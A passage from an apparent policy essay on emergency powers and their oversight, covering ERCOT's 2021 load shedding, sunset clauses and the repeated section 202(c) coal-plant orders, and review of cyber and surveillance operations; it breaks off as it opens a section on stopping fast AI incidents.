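| 2:00 | Ordered more cuts | 10,500 MW | Above 60 Hz by 2:02 |

The frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz at 1:51 and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, which left the operators 4 minutes and 37 seconds to spare. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, later said of a complete shutdown, "That is what we cannot allow to happen" (S&P Global, 2021).

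ERCOT had warned the state's utility commission the previous morning that it might have to declare an emergency, but its operators didn't need the commission's approval to make the cuts. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators had been right to order them.

### What ERCOT had that FirstEnergy lacked

A numerical trigger is useful only if operators monitor the number. ERCOT's operators could see when reserves fell below their 1,430 MW trigger at 1:18, and the first order to cut power to customers went out two minutes later. Their figures were imperfect, because some companies had been slow to update the reserves they reported. FirstEnergy also had numerical limits, and after losing its first line it had 30 minutes to bring the system back within them, but its staff didn't run the analysis that would have revealed the breach.

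The operators also had to decide much for themselves, because the trigger specified when to start cutting but not how much to cut. Cutting the first 1,000 MW brought the frequency back to 60 Hz by 1:26. Then more generators failed, and from 1:50 the operators had to cut in much larger steps.

The operators had training and experience. After the 2003 blackout, NERC required everyone who operated the grid in real time to complete at least five days of emergency training and drills, with realistic simulations. ERCOT had also ordered 4,000 MW of power cuts during a cold spell in February 2011.

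In the 2011 emergency, each Texas utility had a fixed share of the cuts, so nobody had to negotiate. AEP's share was 9.33 percent, or about 373 MW of the 4,000 MW, but at one point it had cut only 171 MW. The city of College Station missed its target by as much as 90 percent during one 17-minute period, and in Brownsville an operator tracking circuits on a paper easel restored more power than was being cut. Other utilities cut about 900 MW more than they had to, which made up for AEP's shortfall. Regulators could fine the utilities that fell short because the fixed shares set how much each had to cut.

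The cuts in 2021 were far larger. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), a list of incidents that companies reported to the Department of Energy, has one entry for 4,966 MW of load shedding in Harris County, which includes Houston. The load shedding affected 1.39 million customers and began at 1:20 a.m., the minute ERCOT gave its first order.

The law was also clearer than in 2003. Mandatory standards required ERCOT to act and the utilities to obey, so anyone who cut off customers that night could cite a binding rule. That protection is weaker than the immunity from lawsuits that the task force wanted, but it makes cutting power part of the job and less of a personal risk.

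MISO's record suggests that clear authority matters. On the same morning in 2021, it declared a local emergency at 4:40 and ordered 500 MW of cuts 15 minutes later. The next evening, it asked neighbouring grids to let it import more power, but they refused because their own lines were under strain. Half an hour later, it ordered another 700 MW of cuts.

### The cost of a correct decision

In Texas, cuts peaked at 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February. FERC (2021) called this the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. ERCOT's order to shed load stayed in force for 70.5 hours, according to *2021 Cold Weather*, slides by NERC's chief technical adviser, Coleman.

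More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power in below-freezing temperatures, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, and FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions worsened by the cold. The dead included a mother and her seven-year-old daughter, poisoned by carbon monoxide, and a disabled 60-year-old man who died of hypothermia. Ice also brought down power lines, so not all of these deaths resulted from ERCOT's orders.

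Load shedding is only partly reversible. An operator can switch the electricity back on, but some of the harm from the cold is permanent, and the harm grows with every hour. A mistaken cut therefore does little damage in half an hour but a great deal in three days.

The utilities had meant to rotate the cuts so that no neighbourhood went without power for long, but they struggled because too few circuits were available. They had to protect hospitals and other critical customers, and to reserve circuits carrying at least a quarter of demand for automatic load shedding, a last line of defence. The cuts were so large that many of the remaining circuits had to stay off.

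Some of the cuts also made the shortage worse. Most of the natural gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers, so utilities could cut power to sites that supplied fuel to power plants. ERCOT had not foreseen this, because it orders the total cut and leaves the choice of circuits to others. Nobody knows how much gas was lost this way, since the weather was also cutting power to these sites. A Texas law passed in June 2021 required regulators to write rules for identifying critical gas facilities, and EOP-011-4 now requires emergency plans to identify and prioritise such facilities.

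Future operators may also have less time to decide than the Texas operators, who had minutes. In 2026 NERC issued an alert about large computing loads, including data centres, after seeing them sharply reduce demand within seconds. These drops leave "little or no room for real-time responses", according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP May 2026 Update Letter* (2026), so NERC told companies to take seven actions in advance, including changing how they study, commission and protect these connections.

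## Do expiry dates keep emergency powers temporary?

Governments more often limit how long officials may use a power than how long they may hold it. A grid operator's power to cut off customers has no expiry date, and neither do the emergency powers of pilots and reactor crews. The public text of Trump's August 2026 cybercrime memorandum doesn't set one either.

An expiry date, or sunset, can apply to the standing grant, to a single order under that grant, or to the declared emergency that activates the grant. If the grant expires, legislators have to decide whether anyone should hold the power. If an order expires, the official who issued it has to decide whether to renew it. If a declaration expires, the president has to confirm that the emergency still exists.

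### From 72 hours to a year

The Pentagon's immediate response authority, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3025.18 (2010, amended in 2012 and 2018), has one of the shortest time limits. If a mayor or other civil authority asks for help in a disaster and there is no time to get approval from above, a military commander may use the people and equipment at hand to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. The commander must immediately report the response up the chain of command and may not use the troops to police civilians.

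Within 72 hours of receiving the request, the commander who started the response must reassess whether the help is still necessary. The response continues until the need has passed or somebody orders it to stop, so it does not end automatically at 72 hours. Under the same directive, commanders may also put down a large, unexpected civil disturbance if they cannot get the president's authorisation in time and local authorities have lost control. The 72-hour check does not apply to this more dangerous power.

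Congress chose a stricter design in 2015, when it added section 215A to the Federal Power Act to deal with cyber attacks, physical attacks and solar storms that threaten the grid. The energy secretary can issue orders only after the president identifies a grid security emergency in writing. Under the eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), an order expires within 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president states in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary. No secretary seems to have issued such an order, so it is unclear how carefully presidents would consider each renewal.

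Section 202(c) of the same Act is much older and looser. It lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a war, or whenever the secretary finds that an emergency exists. The *FAST Act* (2015) limited orders that may conflict with environmental law to 90 days. The secretary may renew them for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the relevant environmental agency, but does not need the president's agreement.

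| Power | Does the grant expire? | Limit on a single use | Who must agree to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response authority | No | None; reassessment within 72 hours | The commander who started it |
| Section 215A | No | 15 days | The energy secretary and the president |
| Section 202(c) | No | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law; otherwise none in the statute | The energy secretary |
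| National Emergencies Act | No | One year for the declaration | The president |

### Seven orders for one coal plant

The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning replacements, and state regulators and MISO, the regional grid operator, had approved the plan. Eight days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) to keep the plant available for 90 days. He has since renewed the order six times. The seventh order runs until 12 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

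The Department of Energy argues that the original emergency has never ended. It points to a federal report on the cold weather of early 2026 as proof that the Midwest needs plants that can run on demand, and Wright said that keeping such plants open "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The sixth order, *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), cited the plant's output of 1.43 million megawatt-hours between January and May 2026 and MISO's warning that supply remained at risk as large new customers connected to the grid.

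That output averages about 395 MW, just over a quarter of the plant's 1,420 MW capacity (Leach 2026, *Cost of the Campbell*). This shows that the plant ran, but not that the region would have run short of power without it.

The wording of the law partly supports the government. An emergency may come from "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", but also from a "shortage" of electricity or of generating facilities, which can build up slowly. A dismantled plant is also hard to bring back, so a secretary who waits until an emergency is certain may act too late to keep the plant available.

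Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first order. At a hearing in May 2026, Michigan and the environmental groups argued that the power was only for imminent emergencies with no alternative, Canary Media reported. Michigan's lawyer said the government's reading would let the secretary override any decision about which plants to keep, "with no limiting principle", according to Utility Dive. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had found that the grid operators did not ask for the first plant orders, in Michigan and Pennsylvania, and had identified no specific danger from the closures when they approved the closures.

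On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously struck down the first order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). It held that section 202(c) applies only when the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and that risk calls for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. The department had offered only "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall", without details of how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

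The plant kept running. *Court strikes Trump order that forced Michigan coal plant to stay open* (House, 2026) explained that the ruling covered only the first of what were then six orders, and that Consumers Energy continued to obey the current one. On 26 October the department asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. The docket showed no decision by 10 November, and the department issued the seventh order on 13 November.

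### A short clock and a slow court

The first order had expired more than a year before the court ruled on it. Opponents of a section 202(c) order must ask the Department of Energy to reconsider before they can sue. They did this for the second Campbell order in September 2025. The department gave its full answer in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* on 21 January 2026, about two months after the second Campbell order had expired.

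So Congress meant the 90-day limit as a restraint, but it also gives the department some protection from the courts. Each order expires before judges can rule on it, and opponents must then challenge the next one separately. September's ruling does not by itself close a plant, though its reasoning probably undermines the later orders too, since the sixth relied on the claim that the conditions behind the first still existed.

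The cost grows in the meantime. According to Utility Dive, Consumers Energy asked federal regulators in January for $42 million to cover the first order, after subtracting $78 million that the plant had earned in MISO's market, and put the net cost from the second order to 31 March 2026 at $138 million. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, though this total may not subtract the plant's earnings. The company had expected that the plan to close the plant would save customers about $600 million by 2040.

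The energy secretary does not pay these bills. *Facility-Specific 202(c) Cost Methodology* (2026), by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the orders, covers seven plants under continuous orders and finds that the owners of six have asked to charge ratepayers. Canary Media reports that a Kentucky utility and the state's Republican attorney general have gone to court over their share of the cost of the Pennsylvania plant.

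This helps explain why Wright keeps renewing the orders. If he let one lapse and a blackout followed, the public would know whom to blame. If he renews one unnecessarily, the cost is spread so thinly across millions of electricity bills in several states that it is hard to notice. He faces the same incentives at every deadline, so 90-day orders can easily become permanent without anyone openly deciding that they should.

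### Emergency power or standing policy?

Officials are using section 202(c) in two very different ways. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 51 numbered orders issued in 2026 by 13 November. Grid operators and utilities had asked for 29 of them, usually to run plants beyond their pollution limits or to call on backup generators. Most of those 29 lasted a few days. The longest, for Guam, ran for about 90 days, and the next longest, in New England, ran for about three weeks including its extension.

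Another 21 orders kept the Sierra Club's seven plants available for roughly 90 days at a time. Whenever one of those orders reached its last day, a new one was in force by the following day. (The remaining order covered a power plant in Maryland.) The same secretary issued both groups of orders under the same statute, but nearly all the requested orders ended when the strain on the grid did.

Officials used this power far less in the past. They used it 29 times before 2000, including 22 times during the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The shortest recent order allowed Texas plants to exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days. A few earlier orders were also long, covering events that lasted more than a year.

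For the seven plants, though, the power has in effect become standing policy. When the Department of Energy announced the seventh Campbell order, it said that "coal generating plants across the country are being saved from premature retirement", which sounds more like an energy policy than a response to a sudden shortage. In the sixth order, the department found that the emergency would continue "both in the near and long term". In Puerto Rico, it has used the same power since 2025 to make the electricity company clear vegetation around its lines, and it renewed those orders again in November 2026. Clearing vegetation is routine maintenance, even though overgrown trees can cause blackouts, as they did in Ohio in 2003.

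### A year at a time since 1979

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress must also meet every six months to consider whether to vote on ending it. The Act was passed after a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that together they made hundreds of special powers available.

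President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. More than 40 emergencies were in force at the start of 2025, and Trump declared several more that year. Most support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, and some may well deserve to continue. But a president can renew an emergency by signing a short notice, without producing new evidence or winning a vote.

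The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress check the president by ending an emergency without his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In the Act's first four decades, Congress never voted on whether to end an emergency. In 2019 it voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency, which the White House had already planned to let expire a month later.

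Trump also declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and the Department of Energy has cited it in some section 202(c) orders, such as *DOE Order No. 202-26-07* (2026). Ending that declaration would not close the Campbell plant, because section 202(c) requires only the secretary's own finding. An expiry date on one emergency power is therefore of little use if officials can rely on another.

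### Do legislators really think again?

Legal scholars have mostly studied sunsets on the grant of power itself, especially in counter-terrorism law. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued for them because they let legislators act now on a new and poorly understood danger and make a better-informed decision later. In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), John Finn doubted that sunsets in anti-terrorism laws produce as much deliberation as their supporters promise.

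The best-known cases support both of them. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. Parliament kept versions of it in force for more than 25 years, then replaced it with a permanent law. In the United States, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

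But in 2007 Canada's parliament refused to renew the powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning in its 2001 anti-terrorism law, and it did not restore them until 2013. In 2015 an expiring part of the Patriot Act gave critics in Congress the leverage to end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier, which gave legislators evidence they had lacked at previous renewals.

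These few prominent cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that an expiry date gives opponents a chance to challenge emergency powers, and that they need new information and enough votes to use it. In the Campbell renewals, opponents had plenty of information about costs and alternatives but no vote, because the official who had issued the previous order decided whether to renew it.

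### What a short clock can break

A sunset on the grant can also end a useful power for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share details of cyber attacks with the government. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 because Congress, deadlocked over the federal budget, did not renew it in time, and reviving it took six weeks.

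Orders can also expire during a crisis. ERCOT's load-shedding order in February 2021 lasted 70.5 hours. If Texas had required operators to renew their permission after 48 hours, they would have had to request it while millions were without heat and the grid was still short of power. If the renewal hadn't come in time, they would have had to reconnect customers they couldn't supply.

The danger is manageable if someone tracks the expiry dates. During the cold spell of January 2026, the department extended five short-term section 202(c) orders for grid operators and utilities before they expired. The utilities had to apply for the extensions while trying to maintain power, but they were evidently able to handle the paperwork. A limit of a few hours would be harder to justify, because the responder would spend much of the emergency requesting extensions.

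Expiry dates are more likely to fail because renewal becomes routine. An official who has to sign a renewal every 15 days will soon have a template for it, and by the tenth renewal may be checking only the dates. More frequent deadlines won't fix that unless renewal also becomes harder or requires someone else's agreement.

### Making renewal harder

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed the best-known way to do this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), after the 11 September attacks. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Ackerman reasoned that a government could persuade some of its opponents if the danger was real and continuing, and that a minority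 should be able to block the extension if it couldn't.

On that timetable, an emergency declared when Wright issued the first Campbell order would have needed the votes of four-fifths of Congress to continue past about the end of 2025. It would almost certainly have ended, because the dispute over coal follows party lines. But the same rule would let a fifth of legislators end a justified emergency, or demand concessions for continuing it. The rising threshold measures how united politicians are, which is only loosely related to how much danger remains.

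South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60 percent. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted just over two years without ever needing a 60 percent vote. A government can avoid a strict renewal rule on one emergency power if another power allows many of the same measures without such a rule.

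Section 215A more modestly requires the president to agree in writing every 15 days. That might restrain an overconfident energy secretary, but not when the president wants the orders as much as the secretary does, as with the coal plants.

The 2026 orders suggest a different condition, that the grid operator must ask for each renewal. This rule would have allowed all 29 requested orders. It might have ended the Campbell orders after 90 days, since MISO had approved the plant's closure and did not ask for the first order. The rule would fail if a grid operator asked only to please the government, or stayed silent to avoid admitting that its planning had gone wrong.

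## Who checks the responder, and when?

An expiry date requires someone to decide whether a power should continue, but it doesn't require anyone to examine how a responder used it. Legislators, judges, independent commissions and accident investigators can all examine that use, but they differ in how soon they learn of a case and whether they can still change its outcome.

### What Congress learns

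Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of any "sensitive military cyber operation". This is the quickest report Congress receives about US cyber commanders. PPD-20, by contrast, required emergency reports only to the president and other agencies.

An operation counts as sensitive if the armed forces intend it to affect a foreign terrorist organisation or a country that the United States is not openly fighting, and if it carries a medium or high risk on at least one measure, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The secretary can also designate other operations as sensitive. Covert actions, which have their own reporting rules, are exempt.

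The Pentagon rates most of these risks itself, and the estimate of political retaliation comes from the operation's own plan. Planners who want an operation to go ahead have a reason to rate its risks low, and a low rating can remove the duty to tell Congress. The law partly guards against this by also requiring notice of operations that turn out to have medium or high collateral effects.

Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a later conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of covered operations, but it still includes only those intended to achieve a cyber effect. A team that quietly gains access to a foreign power grid in case of war may not intend any effect yet, so Congress might hear of the work only at a quarterly briefing.

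Since December 2019, the secretary has also had to tell the two armed services committees about any new authority over cyber operations within 15 days after the president delegates it. This requirement comes from section 1642 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The secretary must notify the committees again within 15 days after approving a concept of operations under that authority, listing the planned activities, their objectives and the countries where they may take place. This second notice may be more useful than the 48-hour one because the committees can receive it before the operations begin.

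These duties replaced stronger ones. A covert action needs a written finding signed by the president, but the 2018 exemption for clandestine military cyber operations lets the secretary of defense approve them instead. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* explains that a signed finding prevents a president from denying knowledge of an operation, which gives the White House a reason to screen out bad ideas. A cyber operation on its own will also almost never trigger the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities, because the executive branch judges "hostilities" largely by the danger to American troops.

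Chesney thinks the notices still make officials more careful, because they know someone outside their own circle will see what they did. In extreme cases Congress might intervene in time to stop an operation. But he adds that nobody will know how well the rules work without extensive interviews with the people who apply them.

### Seventeen months without the rules

Legislators notified of an operation can't easily judge whether it was properly authorised without seeing the rules for authorisation. Congress was in that position after Trump signed NSPM-13 in August 2018.

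In February 2019 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked the president for a copy of the memorandum. By July they had received neither the copy nor a briefing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019). Cyber Command had meanwhile carried out at least two publicly known operations against Russian intelligence agencies and one against Iranian rocket and missile computers. Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, said the White House had "continually stymied" oversight.

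The committee's senior Republican, Mac Thornberry, pointed out that Obama's officials had shared their equivalent rules. He said in July that the White House counsel had agreed to do the same, but months passed without the memorandum. Congress then required its release to the committee in the annual defence act, within 30 days of the president's signature. The president signed the act on 20 December 2019, and the committee read the memorandum in March 2020, more than a month late. C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) quotes Langevin as "more confident that the necessary checks are in place" but still "deeply disappointed" that it had taken over 17 months.

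Langevin's approval carries some weight because he had strongly criticised the secrecy. It also suggests that the White House gained little by withholding a document that reassured one of its sharpest critics. But his approval doesn't establish that commanders followed the rules, because he was judging only the text. MeriTalk's *Langevin Calls Hill Oversight on Cyber Absolutely Essential* reports that he later described himself as "very supportive" of NSPM-13 but still worried about congressional oversight of cyber policy as a whole. The cyber policy commission he belonged to wanted each chamber to create a dedicated committee.

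Langevin also asked for measures of success beyond the number of operations. The Pentagon must now send the defence committees an annual report on its named cyber effects operations, giving each one's purpose, methods, extra cost and impact. The law does not require the Pentagon to assess whether an operation achieved its purpose. In 2021 Congress did tell the Pentagon to develop measures of effectiveness for "hunt forward" missions, in which US teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks.

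### Judges who rule after the start

Surveillance law lets judges end an operation by refusing to approve it, a power Congress lacks under these notice rules. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the US government normally needs an order from a special court to wiretap a suspected foreign spy or terrorist. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the surveillance before getting an order, on terms set out in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*.

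To authorize surveillance without a court order, the attorney general must reasonably conclude that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify it. A judge must be told of the decision when it is made and must receive the full application within seven days. The surveillance must end once it has produced the information sought or a judge refuses the application. If neither happens, it must end after seven days without an order, even if the court is still considering the application.

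If the judge refuses, the government may not use the information as evidence or disclose it in any official proceeding. Officials also may not use or share what they learned about an American without that person's consent. The attorney general can make an exception to this second rule if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. The emergency provision does not itself require anyone to destroy the material. The attorney general, who authorised the surveillance, also assesses compliance.

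A neighbouring provision sets stricter limits on keeping material. If a foreign target unexpectedly enters the United States, an intelligence agency may continue its surveillance for up to 72 hours when a gap would endanger someone's life. If no approval follows, the agency may not keep what it collected during that period unless the attorney general finds a similar threat.

In Britain, most interception warrants need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases, a warrant can take effect before the commissioner approves it. *Lawful interception of communications*, the part of the law that covers these warrants, requires the commissioner to decide by the end of the third working day after issue, so a warrant issued on a Friday could run until the following Wednesday before anyone outside the government had ruled on it.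 A commissioner who refuses approval can order the intercepted material destroyed.

If the judicial commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, it ends and nobody can renew it. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, officers must then stop what they are doing under it as soon as reasonably practicable, and the commissioner can order them to destroy the material they obtained or restrict how they use it. The person who issued the warrant can ask the head of the oversight body, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to reconsider those orders. Anything officers did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful.

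The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also covers official hacking, which it calls equipment interference. A commissioner who refuses a warrant for it has the unusual power to authorise further interference in order to stop the first. Officers who have put software on a suspect's phone, for example, may have to break into the phone again to remove it. Anyone drafting rules for cyber responders would face the same problem, since a responder who must undo an action may need permission to do so.

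Review deadlines depend on having enough reviewers. When the pandemic began in 2020, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, asked the government for more time. *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020), from the commissioner's office (IPCO), reports that the limit for reviewing an urgent warrant rose from three working days to nine, and the warrant's maximum life from five to 12. The regulations that set these longer limits, the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020*, lapsed after 12 months.

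Reviewers also need to see the evidence. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. His office also gets its budget from the home secretary, whose department uses some of the powers the office oversees. That budget fell by about 4 percent for 2025/26, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

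### A commission in Japan, ministers in Australia

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law on 16 May 2025 that lets the authorities enter and disable computers used in serious attacks. The Record reported that an independent panel would authorise operations against attackers' servers in advance.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* reports that the bill would let specially designated police officers enter a compromised system and neutralise the threat if immediate action is necessary to prevent serious harm. They would need the commission's prior approval, but in an emergency they could notify it afterwards.

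This is weaker than the British rule for urgent warrants, under which a judge must still approve or refuse. It also makes the definition of an emergency very important. Cyber attacks often leave little time, so officers could come to use the exception routinely, much as Germany's judges feared that ministers would regularly decide in the cabinet's place. The commission could publish how often the police use each route, which would show whether this is happening without exposing any operation.

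Japan's active cyber defense law is too new to have a track record. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense*, from Nippon.com, gives 2026 as the law's expected start, while *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a phased start with full effect by 2027.

Australia left the decision to intervene with ministers. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended in 2021, lets the government step in when a cyber attack threatens an essential service and the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The home affairs minister can order the owner to act. As a last resort, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, to intervene in the owner's systems, but only if the prime minister and the defence minister agree.

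In Australia, three ministers who answer to parliament must approve the most intrusive step, so voters know whom to hold responsible. But all three belong to the government that wants to intervene, and no one outside it has to agree. Parliament also excluded these decisions from the main statute under which Australians challenge government decisions in court, although the constitution preserves a narrower route. The agency has no standing permission to act first, so it must wait for the ministers even when an attack moves faster than they can decide, which is the situation Japan's exception was written for.

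### What investigators need

Judges and commissions mostly ask whether a responder was entitled to act. Technical investigators need different evidence because they are trying to establish what happened and what would have worked better.

Reviewers need records that nobody can rewrite afterwards. The *Vincennes* inquiry could correct the crew's account only because the ship's computers had recorded the airliner's climb. The 9/11 Commission had no such record of the earlier call that Bush and Cheney remembered. A rule that grants emergency power should therefore require automatic logging that the responder can't switch off and set how long to keep the logs.

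The investigators should also come from outside the chain of command. Navy admirals investigated both the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* incidents, and their reports contained real criticism, but the admirals were judging their own service. The 9/11 Commission was freer to doubt NORAD's claim that it would have intercepted United 93. Outside investigators still need technical help from insiders, who know what the instruments normally display.

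People talk more openly if their words won't be used to punish them. US aviation has gone furthest in providing this protection. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration may not use those reports to penalise them unless they involve accidents or crimes. Federal law also keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, out of lawsuits for damages. These rules cover what people tell investigators, not what they did, so they differ from the liability protection that the 2003 blackout task force wanted for grid operators.

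Finally, investigators need to publish their findings. NERC's requirement for emergency training followed a public report on the 2003 blackout, and it also benefited operators outside Ohio. A secret review can correct the unit involved, but other responders can't learn from it. Some details must stay secret in military and cyber cases, though a public summary can usually explain the error without revealing the target.

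Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's meta-analysis *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants to measure the effect of reviews. People who took part in these debriefs outperformed control groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average debriefed person would outperform about 75 percent of the control group. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a roughly 25 percent improvement, which does not mean 25 percent fewer accidents. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings.

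That is a large effect for such an inexpensive practice, but it only partly applies to emergency powers. The samples were small, averaging 46 people. The debriefs were meant for learning, and participants discussed their own recent work, often on tasks they would soon repeat. A duty officer might use an emergency power only once and then face an inquiry that could end their career. The research supports debriefing after exercises and minor incidents, which give responders the repetition that real emergencies don't. It offers little evidence on whether a formal inquiry deters abuse.

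### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried to build something like the NTSB for cyber attacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022 with members from government and private companies. The board published three reports.

The third, released in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China entered the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials the year before. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft left an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months and amended it only after the board asked repeatedly. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that, at the time, Microsoft supplied only to customers on more expensive plans.

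The board achieved this without the power to compel testimony. Its private-sector members brought expertise, but some worked for companies that competed with those under review or sold the same kinds of product. The board studied attacks and the victims' defences, so it was never a regular check on government responders.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies, and those members never published their findings. An executive order had created the board, so a new administration could dismiss its members with a memo. Congress established the National Transportation Safety Board by statute, which makes its investigations harder to stop. Any body that reviews emergency powers needs similar protection,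 because it will sometimes have to criticise the government that appoints it.

### Too late to matter?

The main objection is that a review after the fact can't undo the harm and tends to approve whatever has already happened. The point about undoing harm is true of only some checks.

| Who checks | When | Can they stop the action? | What can they do about the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's commission | Beforehand, or by notice afterwards in an emergency | Yes, if the police have to ask first | In an emergency, learn what the police did |
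| US congressional committees | Notice within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation | Not by themselves | Hold hearings, and seek to change the law or the budget |
| British judicial commissioner | By the third working day | Yes | Order material destroyed or restrict its use |
| FISA judge | Told at once; full application within seven days | Yes | Refuse an order, which bars most uses of the information |
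| Accident investigators | Usually months later | No | Explain the failure and recommend changes |

A reviewer can reverse an action only while its effects continue. In Texas in 2021, a reviewer with 48 hours to decide could have ended a mistaken load-shedding order early. A reviewer working to the British commissioners' usual deadline might not have ruled until the power was back on. No deadline is short enough for a missile or an attack that wipes a server's only copy of its data, and the reviewer can then only assign blame or change the rules. A drafter should set the deadline by how long the action's effects are likely to last, and rely on ceilings where the effects are immediate and permanent.

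Late review can also remove the benefit of a wrongful action. An official who invents an emergency to start a wiretap gains little if a judge will bar the use of most of what it collects. But a commander who knocks a foreign server offline keeps the benefit even if the whole committee later objects. A judge's review may therefore discourage false emergencies better than a notice to Congress does, even though both come after the action has begun.

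The second half of the objection, that reviewers tend to approve, is harder to test. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought the *Vincennes*'s captain had acted reasonably, and a reviewer who pictures the pressure of those few minutes will often agree. British commissioners refused only nine of the 6,095 applications for targeted interception and hacking warrants they considered in 2024, or about one in 677. They approved 264 urgent interception warrants and 565 urgent hacking warrants that year, nearly a seventh of the total.

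A low refusal rate could mean that commissioners approve applications with little scrutiny, or that officials prepare them carefully because a judge will read them. IPCO reports that commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases across all the powers they review, and that most of those applications then succeeded, some after revision, which suggests that commissioners don't simply approve whatever they receive. But the published figures don't count refusals of urgent warrants separately, so they can't show whether commissioners are more lenient once an operation has begun. Publishing the number of urgent refusals each year would allow a direct comparison.

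## Who could stop a fast AI incident today?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's action, failure or misuse causes or threatens serious harm. The people who run the system can usually stop an incident fastest, because they can switch off their own computers without asking anyone. US officials have no standing power written specifically for stopping AI incidents. In June 2026 they made a company withdraw two models within hours, but had to stretch export law to do it.

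### Who can switch off what

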